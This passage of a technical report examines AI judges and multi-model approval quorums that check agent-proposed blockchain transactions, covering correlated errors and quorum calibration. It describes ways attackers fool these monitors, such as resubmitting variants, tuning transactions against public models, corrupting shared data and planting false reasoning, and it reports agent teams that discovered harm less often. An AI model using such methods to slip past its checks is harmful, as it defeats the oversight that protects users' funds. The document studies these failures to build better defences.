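Machine-written checks call for caution. *VerifierBench* (2026) tested programs that models wrote to check agents' work. In one experiment, between 68 and 75 of the 222 programs in each condition rejected every test case, good or bad, and these programs caused more than 93% of all false rejections. A builder can easily spot such a program by running it on a few transactions known to be sound before putting it into service.

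*NOMOS* (2026) suggests having a model turn a written policy into fixed rules once, then having ordinary code apply them. The conversion took 40 model calls and cost about a dollar or less. On an airline customer-service test, agents completed about as many tasks with these rules as with a model that judged each action, without the 347 calls the judging model needed. People can also read and correct the rules before relying on them.

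### Later tests and newer models

GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its scores are weak evidence of how current models perform. Replacing it would probably improve some checks. When Yao and colleagues varied the model inside Arbiter, an 8-billion-parameter Llama caught 49% of the adversarial faults on Compound and a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model caught 98%, close to GPT-4o. Ghosh's test is the best indication of how a 2026 model performs as the only judge. Its scenarios differ too much from INTENT-TX-18K for a direct comparison, but Claude Opus 5.5 still missed 25 of 60 harmful transactions, including some that a simple list would have stopped.

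Later benchmarks do not show how well validators handle real requests. *Intent2Tx* (2026) again has a model write requests from existing transactions, and it tests whether models can produce transactions, not check them. Kumar and colleagues wrote their own requests, including vague and contradictory ones, but they also tested models on producing transactions. In October 2026, *Measuring Where Intent Gets Lost in Agentic Smart Contract Synthesis* still listed scoring agents' transactions against their users' requests as future work. A builder therefore needs a private test set of requests that real users wrote before any transaction existed, with a person's verdict on each proposed transaction.

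### What the error rates mean in a day

The balance of good and bad cases in practice is nothing like the benchmark's. Suppose agents submit 10,000 proposals a day, of which 10 are bad. On Compound, Arbiter passed 3.0% of the bad cases and accepted 99.56% of the sound ones, so it would refuse 0.44% of the 9,990 sound proposals:

*bad proposals passed = 10 × 0.030 = 0.3*

*sound proposals refused = 9,990 × 0.0044 ≈ 44*

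The same calculation for all three services gives these daily figures:

| Service | Bad, passed | Bad, refused | Sound, refused | Share of refusals that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compound | 0.3 | 9.7 | 44 | 18% |
| CoW | 0.2 | 9.8 | 942 | 1% |
| Uniswap | 0.01 | 9.99 | 10 | 50% |

Arbiter is only about one percentage point less accurate on CoW than on Compound, but it would refuse over 20 times as many sound proposals on CoW, because it accepted only 90.57% of the sound cases there. When nearly all proposals are sound, the workload depends mostly on the rate of false refusals. At its rates in Ghosh's test, Claude Opus 5.5 would pass about 4 of the 10 bad proposals and refuse about 1,500 sound ones, or about 170 with the simulation.

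The figures are averages, and bad proposals often share a cause. If one bug produces all ten of a day's bad proposals and Arbiter treats them alike, then at the Compound rate all ten pass on about one such day in 33 and none pass on the others. Ten losses in one day are harder to absorb than a steady loss of 0.3 a day.

### Which refusals should go to people

If each review takes three minutes, reviewing every refusal would take about 2.7 hours a day with the Compound figures. With the CoW figures, it would take 48 hours a day, which is full-time work for six people. A reviewer on CoW would see roughly 96 sound transactions for every bad one and might soon approve transactions by habit.

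Reviewers can then let through more bad transactions than the validator does. If they reject 90% of the bad transactions they see, then with the CoW figures they would approve about one bad transaction a day, five times as many as Arbiter passed by itself.

Most refusals need not reach a reviewer. If the encoded minimum is 0.48 and the mandate's is 0.50, the gate can return the transaction with the reason, and the agent can correct it. The corrected version must pass every check again. Chen and colleagues allowed only one such repair. Some limit is necessary, because an agent under an attacker's control could keep submitting variations. If each has an independent 3% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 33 gets through is 63%. An agent should therefore be suspended after several refusals in a row.

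Unclear requests should go back to the user, not to a reviewer, who would have to guess.

Reviewers can then concentrate on disagreements. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* describes a judge that can answer "unsure" as well as "block" or "approve", and a later stage for human approval. *Who Makes the Decision?* (2026) describes a system for spotting illicit cryptocurrency transactions that runs a rule and a model judge separately and sends a case to human review when they disagree. The judge does not receive the risk scores, so it cannot repeat them. A gate should not treat hard limits this way. If a rule finds a sanctioned address, the gate should block the transaction even if the model approves it.

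A stronger model can also recheck a transaction before a person reviews it. *FinHarness* (2026) routes the checks on finance agents between a cheap judge model and a stronger one. It reduced the success rate of attacks from 38.3% to 15.0% and made 4.7 times fewer calls to the stronger model than a version that always used it. The second model may miss the same errors as the first, so rechecking is safer for reducing false refusals of small transactions than for approving large ones.

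In the remaining cases, the decision should depend on the amount at stake. With the CoW figures, a refused transaction has about a 1% chance of being bad. If a bad one would lose the full 1,500 USDC, approving it without review loses about 15 USDC on average, perhaps little more than three minutes of a specialist's time would cost. With the Compound figures, the average loss is about 270 USDC, so review is clearly worthwhile. For a small transaction with a low chance of being bad, leaving it refused and letting the user try again may be cheapest.

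Reviewers should see the request, the full list of effects and every failed check, because Arbiter's main reason can mislead them. On the bad cases, that reason matched the labelled fault type 73.4% of the time on Compound, 67.7% on CoW and 74.7% on Uniswap. Many of the mismatches are harmless. In one, a repayment of about 35,000 USDC went to a contract whose address began like the real one but ended in 751f instead of 7563. The benchmark labelled this as an attack and Arbiter classified it as a technical fault, but its explanation included both addresses, which a reviewer needs to see.

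## Why several AI approvers can agree on a wrong transaction

A gate with a single AI judge has no protection against that judge's blind spots. A gate can instead ask several models and execute a transaction only if most approve. Suppose a gate has seven AI approvers and a quorum of five. Each approver receives the swap, the user's mandate and the readings of the state, and returns a signed vote to approve, reject or abstain. If five approve the same transaction based on the same material, their signed votes form a certificate and the ledger accepts the swap.

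He and Yu call the weakness in this arrangement the Honest Quorum Problem. In their sense, an approver is honest if it signs with its own key, answers on time and never signs two contradictory votes. An honest approver may still misjudge the transaction, which they call an epistemic fault. Agreement protocols allow for some Byzantine participants, which may lie or collude, but assume that all the others apply the rules correctly. That assumption is reasonable for a balance check, because working software always gets the same sum, but much less reasonable when applying the rule takes judgment.

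The damage from epistemic faults depends on whether approvers make the same mistake. If several make unrelated mistakes about a sound swap, it may get too few approvals and the user has to wait, but if five overlook the same defect in a bad swap, it goes through.

### A valid certificate for a wrong swap

Approvers can agree on a transaction that is semantically invalid. Suppose a user wants at least 0.50 WETH, but the agent encodes a minimum of 0.48. The transaction is then invalid, with V(x, s) = 0, even if every approver accepts it.

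1. None of the seven approvers is malicious.
2. Five of them overlook the wrong minimum. Each signs one approval, on time, for exactly the same transaction, state and evidence. The other two abstain.
3. The certificate rule asks for five genuine signatures from different approvers on the same item. It has them, so the certificate is well formed.
4. The ledger's nodes check the certificate and all record the same decision, which means that they have reached agreement.
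5. The encoded minimum is still 0.48, so V(x, s) is still 0.

Every participant followed the protocol, so no node has a violation to report. The proof also holds for human approvers. It shows that the failure can happen but doesn't establish how often it does.

### Why a better counting rule does not help

Work by He and Yu shows that requiring more signatures or giving some approvers more weight cannot guarantee a correct result, because the same signed votes can occur whether the transaction is valid or invalid.

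Suppose, in an example modeled on the KelpDAO theft, that seven AI approvers guard a bridge, and the nodes they consult report that somebody has burned 116,500 rsETH on another ledger. The burn may have taken place, or an attacker may have altered the nodes to report a burn that never happened. Either way, the approvers receive the same data and all seven approve, so their signed votes are the same too.

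A rule based only on the votes must give the same answer whether or the burn happened or not, because the votes are identical in both cases. Accepting them means the bridge could pay out for a burn that never happened, while rejecting them means an honest customer could not withdraw. Raising the quorum from five to seven or weighting the votes doesn't help, since all seven approvers approved. The only safe rule of this kind would reject every possible set of votes, so no customer could ever withdraw.

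Approvers may all cast the same wrong vote because their data is false or because they all misread accurate data. He and Yu's proof places no limit on how often approvers err together, and without a limit, a group could certify a given bad transaction every time. Real approvers do better than that, but a builder who relies on their votes is assuming a limit on their shared errors and cannot confirm it from the votes alone.

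### The common-mode floor

A common-mode failure has one cause that makes several approvers fail together. If the cause sways enough approvers to fill a quorum, a wrong certificate forms every time it occurs. Wrong certificates must therefore be at least as frequent as the cause:

*P(wrong certificate) ≥ P(shared cause that sways a quorum)*

Suppose that each of seven approvers independently misses 5% of bad transactions. The chance that at least five of them miss a given bad transaction is about 6 in a million. Now suppose that all seven run the same model, which mistakes a certain fake token for the real one, and that 2% of bad transactions use this token. That chance is now at least 2%, more than 3,000 times as high.

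Using 70 copies instead of seven and raising the quorum to 50 would not change the 2%. The extra copies reduce only the risk from separate mistakes, which was already tiny.

Different models can also fail from a shared cause. He and Yu's list of such causes includes training data, prompts, retrieved documents, software tools and the provider's infrastructure. Seven different models that relied on the same altered nodes would probably all have approved the KelpDAO payout.

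### Four kinds of outside grounding

He and Yu conclude that votes can guarantee semantic validity only with support from at least one of the following:

- A fixed test that computes the right answer. He and Yu call it a validity oracle, which has nothing to do with the oracles that supply prices. For the minimum in the swap, comparing 0.48 with the 0.50 in the mandate is such a test.
- A trusted verifier, meaning a person or program whose judgment the system accepts as correct.
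- A measured limit on how many approvers will wrongly approve the same transaction.
- Independent evidence that the transaction is right, such as a proof of the burn that does not pass through the approvers' own nodes.

Each of the four options shifts trust to something else, and He and Yu do not claim that any one of them is indispensable. The fixed test fails if the mandate itself contains 0.48, and KelpDAO's bridge had a trusted verifier that signed a false statement. The measured limit is the only option that improves the vote itself. He and Yu use it in their formulas for setting a quorum, but it holds only for the kind of work on which it was measured.

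### An old problem with independent programs

The first of these results can fairly be called obvious, since any committee can be unanimous and wrong. He and Yu acknowledge that researchers on consensus have long treated validity as a separate requirement from agreement. The benefit of using several approvers depends on how often their mistakes coincide. Five of seven good approvers would almost never miss the same defect if their mistakes were independent, but all seven would be no better than one if their mistakes always coincided. He and Yu illustrate their method with invented numbers and do not measure how often real approvers make the same mistakes.

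Software engineers faced this question decades earlier. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs for the same specification, and the system compares the results, in the hope that different teams will make different mistakes. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this hope in an experiment published in 1986. As He and Yu recount, separately written programs failed together, so engineers could not assume that failures would be independent just because the teams had worked separately.

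Independence is even harder to assume for language models. Developers often train them on overlapping text and refine them with similar methods. An operator who buys access to three commercial models usually cannot find out how much they have in common.

### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared several hundred models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On another leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

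Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and another from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between the two, so an operator could have chosen them as independent approvers and received the same wrong answer from both.

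Models' errors can overlap more in specialised fields. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

An approval vote is simpler than a multiple-choice question because the only wrong answer on a bad transaction is to approve it. Two approvers that both make this mistake therefore always reinforce each other. For an approval gate, it is more useful to measure how often approvers are wrong about the same item. Researchers express this as a correlation, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the approvers always fail on the same items.

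Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured it for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. The models had to say which of two responses was better, and 400 of the pairs came from a public benchmark with known answers. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. If two approvers each have an error rate *e* and their errors have correlation *ρ*, then

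*P(both wrong) = e² + ρ × e × (1 − e)*

If two approvers each err in 8% of cases and their errors are independent, both will be wrong in 0.64% of cases. A correlation of 0.56 between their errors raises this to about 4.8%. Hossain and colleagues report a similar increase, with joint errors 7.7 times as frequent as independence would predict.

If an approver misses 8% of the 10 bad proposals a day in the earlier example, it lets through 0.8 a day. A second, independent approver would reduce this to about 0.06 a day, or one every 16 days. With the measured correlation, the two approvers still let through about 0.5 a day, or one every two days.

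Shared errors also limit how much a majority vote can improve accuracy. On the 400 pairs, the majority of the three models was right 93.3% of the time, slightly above their average of 92%. On 300 pairs from a dataset about safety, the majority was right only 68.0% of the time, below their average of 71%.

### Nine judges with two votes' worth of evidence

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a larger panel, with nine models from seven model families. Two of the tests asked whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A third asked which of two explanations fits a situation better. The reference answer was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli then estimated how many independent judges would supply the same amount of information:

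*effective votes = judges ÷ (1 + (judges − 1) × average correlation)*

*9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18*

At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would supply only about 2.6 effective votes. The formula describes how much information the votes contain. It does not predict the accuracy of a majority, as Hossain and colleagues caution. But direct comparisons of accuracy also favour the best single model:

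| Test | Models | Majority vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, sentence pairs from MNLI | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Kohli, sentence pairs from SNLI | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Kohli, choice of explanation | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |

The table is somewhat unfair to voting because the best model was chosen after the scores were known. A builder who doesn't know which model is best may still prefer a majority vote to a randomly chosen model. To identify the best model, the builder needs test cases with known answers, which are already a form of outside grounding.

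For 98.4% of the questions in the Colombian test, at least one model had the right answer, but the votes did not show which model was right.

Unanimous votes matter most for an approval gate because they look like the strongest possible evidence. In Kohli's main test of 1,000 items, all nine judges gave the same answer on 319 and were wrong on 29 of these. Unanimous answers were right 90.9% of the time, more often than majority answers in general, but nine independent judges of this quality would have been wrong on almost none of the 319. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so the error rate should be lower on clearer questions.

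Unanimity is least reliable on hard questions. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) examined eight candidate answers per medical question. On three ordinary test sets, between 13% and 22% of the unanimous answers were wrong. On a set written for experts, all eight answers still agreed on 29% of the questions, and 79% of those answers were wrong. A gate that sends only split votes to a person for review would have missed all these errors.

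None of these tests used transactions. The closest evidence is the experiment by Yao and colleagues, in which five votes by one model helped little. Results could be worse under attack, because the figures above are averages over questions that weren't chosen to fool the panel. An attacker can try many versions of a transaction on public models and submit one that fools enough of them. He and Yu warn that a limit measured on ordinary work does not hold against an attacker who chooses the cases.

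### Why one correlation figure is not enough

Two panels can have the same individual error rates and the same correlations, and still carry different risks. Suppose that two panels of three approvers each examine 100 bad transactions. Every approver misses 10 of them, and every pair of approvers has 4 misses in common. The misses can still fall in different places:

| Bad transactions missed by | Panel A | Panel B |
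|---|---|---|
| All three approvers | 4 | 0 |
| Exactly two | 0 | 12 |
| Exactly one | 18 | 6 |

If the rule requires all three approvals, panel A lets through 4 bad transactions and panel B none. If two approvals are enough, panel A still lets through 4, but panel B lets through 12. The pairwise correlation is 0.33 in both panels, so it cannot show how often a full quorum fails on the same transaction. A builder has to count those failures directly.

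Combining models of different strengths seems to reduce the overlap in their errors. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small open ones. Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8. But the small models also made more mistakes, and the majority's accuracy rose only from 90.0% to 91.5%, still below the 93.3% that GPT, Claude and Grok had reached by themselves.

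More elaborate ways of combining answers have had mixed results. *Learning to Trust the Crowd* (2026) trained a separate model to weigh the answers of several others. On questions with a tempting falsehood among the options, it chose the falsehood 26.1% of the time, compared with 36.4% for a majority vote and 33.7% for the best single model. The established weighting methods that Kohli tested closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges, even with access to the correct answers.

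### Approvers that influence each other

If approvers can see each other's votes, an early mistake may spread. In *One Axis, No Brake*, Hu showed small open models how other models had answered a question and let them revise their own answers. Groups that began mostly right usually ended right, but groups that began mostly wrong settled on a wrong consensus. On one set of questions about common misconceptions, the final consensus was right at most 32% of the time in groups with a poor start and at least 71% in groups with a good one. Increasing the group from 6 to 24 agents did not help, and when only a minority was correct, it lost in 71% to 100% of cases.

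Hu also explains why harmful revisions are hard to filter out. A revision does harm when it replaces a correct answer, so a filter would have to identify which original answers were correct, and anyone who could do that reliably would not need the discussion. In Hu's tests, providing outside information before the revision was more promising than filtering after it. A panel should therefore collect all votes before revealing any.

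Agents may also check less when they belong to a team. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same task to a single Claude agent and to a team of nine agents (one manager and eight programmers). Each had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The task set a target for catching cases and a limit on cost, and no program could meet both.

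The teams' programs caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agents' programs. The gap was 59 percentage points with Claude Mythos Preview, 36 with Opus 4.7 and about 1 with Sonnet 4.6. According to an analysis of the transcripts, the teams tested the finished program less often, discovered harm less often, and did less about it when they found it. These differences statistically accounted for 84% of the average gap.

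A second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, provides weaker evidence. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points. The same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program and able to change any part of it. Even with this remedy, Opus 4.6 was about 8 points behind the single agent on the news task.

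Srinivasan and colleagues studied only Claude models, and their agents built software instead of voting on transactions. But the programming agents tended to stay within their assigned parts, and approvers can divide their work in the same way. One may check the token addresses, another the price and a third the spending permissions. If none of them compares the whole transaction with the request, each can do its part correctly and they can still all approve the wrong swap.

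### GenLayer and the case for agreement

GenLayer, the ledger whose validators run AI models, relies on agreement more directly than most systems. The contract's developer chooses how the validators test a proposed answer:

- For answers with one exact form, each validator works out its own and accepts the proposal only if the two are identical.
- For answers that may vary, each validator does the task and compares its result with the proposal under a rule from the developer. For example, the rule could accept two prices that differ by less than 1%.
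- For open-ended tasks such as a summary, the validators can skip the task itself. Each asks its model whether the proposed text meets written criteria.

Judging a finished answer takes less work than producing another, but it gives every validator the same starting point. If the proposed summary omits an important fact, a validator that hasn't read the original closely may not notice. A validator that does the whole task itself is more likely to catch an error, unless the web page they all read is false.

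GenLayer's defenders can reasonably argue that agreement among its validators is some evidence that a decision is correct. Operators can use different models, so a flaw in one model won't necessarily affect the others. Encrypted votes stop validators from copying the majority, and appeals make it harder for a few careless or bribed validators to decide a case.

The defenders also cite Condorcet's jury theorem. If voters decide independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a majority vote is more likely to be correct in a larger group. Suppose 70% of validators would judge a question correctly. A random group of 5 then has an 84% chance of a correct majority, while a group of 11 has a 92% chance, so being able to appeal to the larger group is valuable.

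But if 70% of the validators would get the question wrong, the same calculation gives the group of 5 a 16% chance of being right and the group of 11 only 8%. Appeals can correct an unlucky selection of validators, but they make the result worse when most validators share the mistake. The measurements above suggest that this happens much more often than it would if validators made errors independently. Using different models helps only as far as their errors differ, so GenLayer's case would be stronger with a test of how often a majority of its actual validators gets questions with known answers wrong.

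New evidence may help an appeal more than additional voters. In *Unanimously Wrong*, retrieved documents contradicting a unanimous answer overturned 14% to 27% of the wrong answers and only 3% to 6% of the right ones. An instruction to play devil's advocate, without documents, overturned none of 746 unanimous answers. An appeal could therefore require the challenger to supply evidence that the first group had not seen. Validators would have to check the source of that evidence, because a challenger could plant false claims. This requirement would improve appeals but not make them reliable, since most wrong answers survived even genuine counter-evidence.

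### Certifying the reasons as well

Five approvers can approve the same transaction for five incompatible reasons. One might accept a minimum of 0.48 WETH because it misread the mandate, and another because it thought the user had agreed to a change. A certificate that records only "approve" doesn't show these reasons, so requiring approvers to agree on them too seems natural.

Xu, Ounis and colleagues (2026), in *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, built a protocol called H-CSC to do this. In their main test, ten agents, of which two were malicious, judged whether evidence supported a claim about the climate. Each gave a verdict and its reasons. The protocol worked as follows:

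1. It found the verdict with the most votes and stopped if fewer than five agents had chosen it.
2. It converted each agent's answer, including its reasons, into a list of numbers that represents the meaning, and looked for at least five similar answers with that verdict.
3. If it found them, the agents signed a certificate containing the verdict and a compact numerical summary of the answers.
4. If it did not, they signed the verdict alone, provided that it led by at least one vote. Otherwise the protocol stopped without a decision.

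Requiring similar reasons as well as matching verdicts adds no safety if both kinds of certificate have to meet the same standard. A verdict must lead by more than two votes to guarantee that two malicious agents have not changed which verdict leads among the honest ones. The same guarantee based on reasons requires at least seven agents with the same verdict and similar reasons. That leaves at most three of the ten votes for anything else, so the verdict leads by at least four, and any case that passes the test of reasons also passes the test of votes.

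Xu and colleagues confirmed this on 50 tasks, where the two methods certified the same cases. Both methods certified 72% of the tasks when the malicious agents answered without seeing the other answers, and 64% when they could read the honest answers first.

The vote margin gave some indication of whether the certified verdict matched the one most honest agents held, but the similarity of the agents' reasons was a worse predictor than guessing.

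Xu and colleagues also found a flaw in their original protocol. In one case, five honest agents said that the evidence was insufficient and three said that it supported the claim. Two malicious agents voted with the three, which produced a tie. The protocol broke ties in favour of "support", found five similar answers for that verdict, and issued a full certificate. It checked that the winning verdict had more votes than the other only when certifying a verdict without reasons. Requiring a lead of at least one vote for both kinds of certificate fixed the flaw.

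Malicious agents could also vote with the honest majority and corrupt only the reasons. In a small trial with 40 such attacks, 70% to 100% of the corrupted answers entered the certified group, depending on the type. Honest agents explained the same verdict in such different ways that the false explanations did not stand out. In a larger comparison, counting shared words detected these attacks better than the trained model that H-CSC used. An attacker could probably defeat the word count by copying the honest agents' vocabulary.

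The summary of the answers is more useful for later audits. If the operator has deleted the approvers' full texts for privacy, an auditor can still check a later account of why they approved against the certified summary. Xu and colleagues tested 150 faithful accounts and 200 false ones, all with the correct verdict. Given one of each, the comparison would rate the false account as more suspicious about 74% of the time. With a certificate containing only the verdict or an ordinary hash of the texts, the rate was no better than 50%.

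This helps only modestly. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of faithful accounts, the auditor caught only 21% of false ones. The method worked best when someone had replaced the whole line of reasoning, and poorly when they had only widened or narrowed a claim. It also has no advantage if the auditor has the original texts and can compute the same summary from them. An operator who is allowed to keep the approvers' full reasons should therefore store them, with a signed hash to show that nobody has changed them.

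## Choosing the approvers and the number of approvals required

The builder of a panel of AI approvers has to decide which models to include, what each one reads and how many must approve. In *The Honest Quorum Problem*, He and Yu give formulas for the number of approvals required, but these work only if someone has measured how often the approvers make the same mistake.

### Three conditions on the quorum

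The formulas use five quantities:

- **N** is the number of approvers.
- **q** is the quorum.
- **f** is the largest number of approvers that may be Byzantine, including any that refuse to vote.
- **e** is a bound on how many honest approvers will approve the same wrong transaction.
- **u** is a bound on how many honest approvers will fail to give a sound transaction a usable approval, for example because they reject it, abstain or answer too late.

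**Semantic validity requires a quorum q > f + e.** A wrong transaction can collect at most f approvals from Byzantine approvers and e from honest ones who err, so it cannot reach a quorum larger than that sum.

**Agreement requires 2q − N > f.** Two conflicting certificates contain at least 2q signatures from only N approvers, so at least 2q − N approvers must have signed both. If that number is larger than f, at least one of them is honest. Honest approvers never sign conflicting certificates, so the two certificates cannot both exist.

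**Progress requires q ≤ N − f − u.** In the worst case, all f Byzantine approvers stay silent and u honest ones give no usable approval, so the remaining N − f − u approvers must be enough to fill the quorum of q.

The quantity e does not appear in the agreement condition because an honest approver that misjudges a transaction still signs only once. If nobody ever misjudged a transaction, e and u would be zero and the formulas would reduce to the classical rule for Byzantine faults, which requires a panel of four and a quorum of three to tolerate one Byzantine approver.

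The agreement condition matters most when the certificates determine which of two conflicting transactions takes effect. On Ethereum, each transaction from an account carries a counter, and only one transaction with a given counter value can execute. A panel that guards a single account could therefore arguably do without this condition.

### Seven approvers, then nine

He and Yu illustrate the formulas with invented figures for two panels of seven, each with at most one Byzantine approver. The first two rows below show their example, and the other two extend it to nine approvers.

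| Panel | N | f | e | u | Least q for validity | Least q for agreement | Greatest q for progress | Usable q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven copies of one model | 7 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 7 | 5 | 4 | None |
| Seven mixed approvers | 7 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Nine mixed approvers | 9 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 6 or 7 |
| Nine with more shared errors | 9 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 8 | 6 | 7 | None |

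A panel of the seven copies must require all seven approvals to keep out a wrong transaction, but only four approvals are guaranteed for a sound one. Adding copies would not help. If one blind spot affects every honest copy, e equals N − f, and the validity condition becomes q > N, which no panel can meet.

Going from seven mixed approvers to nine gives the builder a choice of quorum if e and u stay the same. The two new approvers can add at most two wrong approvals, which would raise e to 4 and still allow a quorum of 6 or 7. For e to reach 6, something must also change for the original seven. For example, the operator could connect all nine approvers to one data supplier to save money.

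Unreliable new approvers can also make a panel unworkable. If both new approvers often time out and u rises from 1 to 3, only five approvals are guaranteed, but a panel of nine needs six approvals to reach agreement.

The bounds e and u are statistical. In He and Yu's example, each has up to a 5% chance of failing, so both hold at least 90% of the time. If e fails for 5% of bad transactions and agents submit 10 bad ones a day, the protection could fail about once every two days. That may be acceptable for small swaps, but a builder protecting large transfers needs a stricter bound, which usually means a larger e and far more test cases.

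### Choosing between six and seven

When several quorums satisfy the conditions, the choice depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, express this as a ratio:

*κ = (share of bad proposals × cost of approving one) ÷ (share of sound proposals × cost of refusing one)*

Suppose that 10 of 10,000 proposals are bad, approving a bad one loses 1,500 USDC, and refusing a sound one costs 3 USDC in delay and staff time:

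*κ = (10 × 1,500) ÷ (9,990 × 3) ≈ 0.5*

If each bad proposal would instead lose 150,000 USDC, κ is about 50. Raising κ never lowers the quorum needed, so a panel of nine might require six approvals for small swaps and seven for large transfers.

Li and Hai tested this approach on 174,384 votes by 28 models, which checked facts, mathematical solutions, computer code and the truth of common beliefs. They estimated each panel's error rates from half of the items, chose a quorum, and measured its performance on the other half. They calculated loss as the percentage of good items refused plus κ times the percentage of bad items approved. A simple majority had an average loss of 60.25. Choosing the quorum to minimize expected loss, assuming independent errors, reduced this to 52.50, and accounting for shared errors reduced it to 50.77.

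Most of the improvement therefore came from considering costs, which a builder can do before measuring any correlations. But the two methods of choosing a quorum disagreed in about 41% of cases, so the correlations often change which quorum is chosen. The experiment covered values of κ from 0.25 to 4, well below the value for the large transfers.

Requiring more approvals does not always give stronger evidence that a transaction is right. Li and Hai show that unanimous approval can be a warning sign if approvers' errors coincide more often on bad transactions than on good ones. A gate that waives other checks after a unanimous vote could then waive them for the transactions that most need checking.

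### What each approver reads

*The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes measuring a panel's dependence on shared data by counting the fewest upstream faults that could together reach enough approvers to fill a quorum. When a quorum is five of seven approvers, the count is one if a single data supplier serves five of them. If no supplier serves more than two approvers, an attacker would have to corrupt at least three suppliers.

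Adding approvers without raising the quorum cannot increase this count, because every group that could meet the quorum before still can. To increase it, the builder has to separate the sources or raise the quorum.

He and Yu simulated panels of three in which one source of evidence was false. The figures show how often the panel approved an unsafe action:

| Panel | Two of three must approve | All three must approve |
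|---|---|---|
| One model, shared evidence | 97.3% | 74.4% |
| Three models, shared evidence | 96.8% | 72.7% |
| One model, separate evidence | 6.7% | 0.1% |
| Three models, separate evidence | 6.7% | 0.1% |

He and Yu programmed the approvers in this simulation instead of using language models. They set the probability that each approver would fail when its evidence was false, so the results follow from their assumptions. The model labels made no difference because the simulated fault was in the evidence. Real models might notice that a report looks suspicious, or all misread an accurate one. He and Yu have also written 120 tasks for testing real models, each with three separate evidence packages, but report no results from them.

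In the simulation, when one source was false, approvers with separate evidence disagreed in about 91% of runs, compared with 26% for approvers who shared evidence. This suggests that a gate should treat a split vote as a reason to compare the sources, even if enough approvers voted yes.

The swap's approvers can use different nodes and price oracles, but they all have to read the same mandate, so an error in the mandate affects all of them.

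Giving approvers separate evidence complicates the certificate. In *The Honest Quorum Problem*, votes count together only if they refer to the same evidence package, to prevent anyone from combining judgments about different situations. A builder can reconcile the two designs by hashing a list of all the packages. Every vote then refers to the same list and records which package the approver read.

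### Votes and vetoes

A fixed rule should still be able to stop a transaction by itself. If it had only one of seven votes, five mistaken models could outvote it.

Giving every cautious approver a veto would stop too many sound transactions. Chen and colleagues tested a check on mandates and other lists of requirements that a model has extracted from a request. On recorded runs, the check blocked every unsafe decision caused by their planted instructions, but it also refused 45.8% of harmless requests with Qwen3-8B, 22.2% with gemma-4-12b and 11.1% with gpt-oss-20b.

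Correctly completed requests fell by only 8.3, 0 and 2.8 percentage points respectively, because many of the refused requests would have failed anyway. But Chen and colleagues had derived the check's word lists from the same templates as the attacks, so the check would probably catch fewer attacks in practice. Such a check would raise u if used as a voter. If used as a veto, it would add its refusals to the panel's, so a builder should measure its false refusals before choosing its role.

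### Measuring the two bounds

The values of e and u belong to one panel doing one kind of work. He and Yu describe a calibration procedure for cloud systems, which a builder could adapt to a ledger as follows:

1. Define the work, such as swaps on two named exchanges below 10,000 USDC, including the tools, data sources and policies that the approvers will use.
2. Collect sound and bad transactions and label them before any approver sees them. The labels should come from executable tests or documented human judgments, not from the panel.
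3. Give each approver its own evidence package, as in real use, and keep the votes hidden from the others.
4. For every bad case, count how many approvers approved it. For every sound case, count how many failed to give a usable approval.
5. Set e and u with a margin for sampling error, and choose q from the three conditions.
6. Test that q on kinds of transaction that played no part in choosing it, and on deliberate attacks.
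7. Sign a record of the results, the exact configuration and an expiry date.

Suppose that the seven mixed approvers examine 500 bad transactions, with these results:

| Approvers who approved the bad transaction | Cases |
|---|---|
| 0 | 380 |
| 1 | 80 |
| 2 | 30 |
| 3 | 7 |
| 4 or more | 3 |

The builder wants 95% confidence that, in at least 95% of cases, no more than e approvers will approve a bad transaction. Based on the binomial distribution, a sample of 500 cases meets this standard if at most 16 are exceptions, meaning that more than e approvers approve the bad transaction. There are 40 exceptions if e is 1 and 10 if e is 2, so the panel's e is 2.

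The three cases in the last row remain a risk, because a single Byzantine approver could have completed a quorum of five.

Hossain and colleagues likewise recommend measuring shared errors on a small trusted set and choosing the voting method before applying it to new data. They found that ignoring shared errors can make one system look significantly better than another when the evidence does not support this. This happened in up to 28% of their comparisons, so a builder comparing two candidate panels could pick the wrong one.

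He and Yu suggest that a calibration should expire after 30 days at most. It should expire sooner if anyone changes a model, the data sources that approvers search or the tools they use, or if an audit finds a wrong approval. The operator should also retest the approvers after a prompt change. Commercial providers may update a model without announcing it, so the operator should keep running a few known cases to detect changes in behaviour.

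Before each vote, the gate should confirm that the panel has been tested on this kind of transaction and that the configuration still matches the record. If a panel has been tested only on swaps, its e for loans is unknown.

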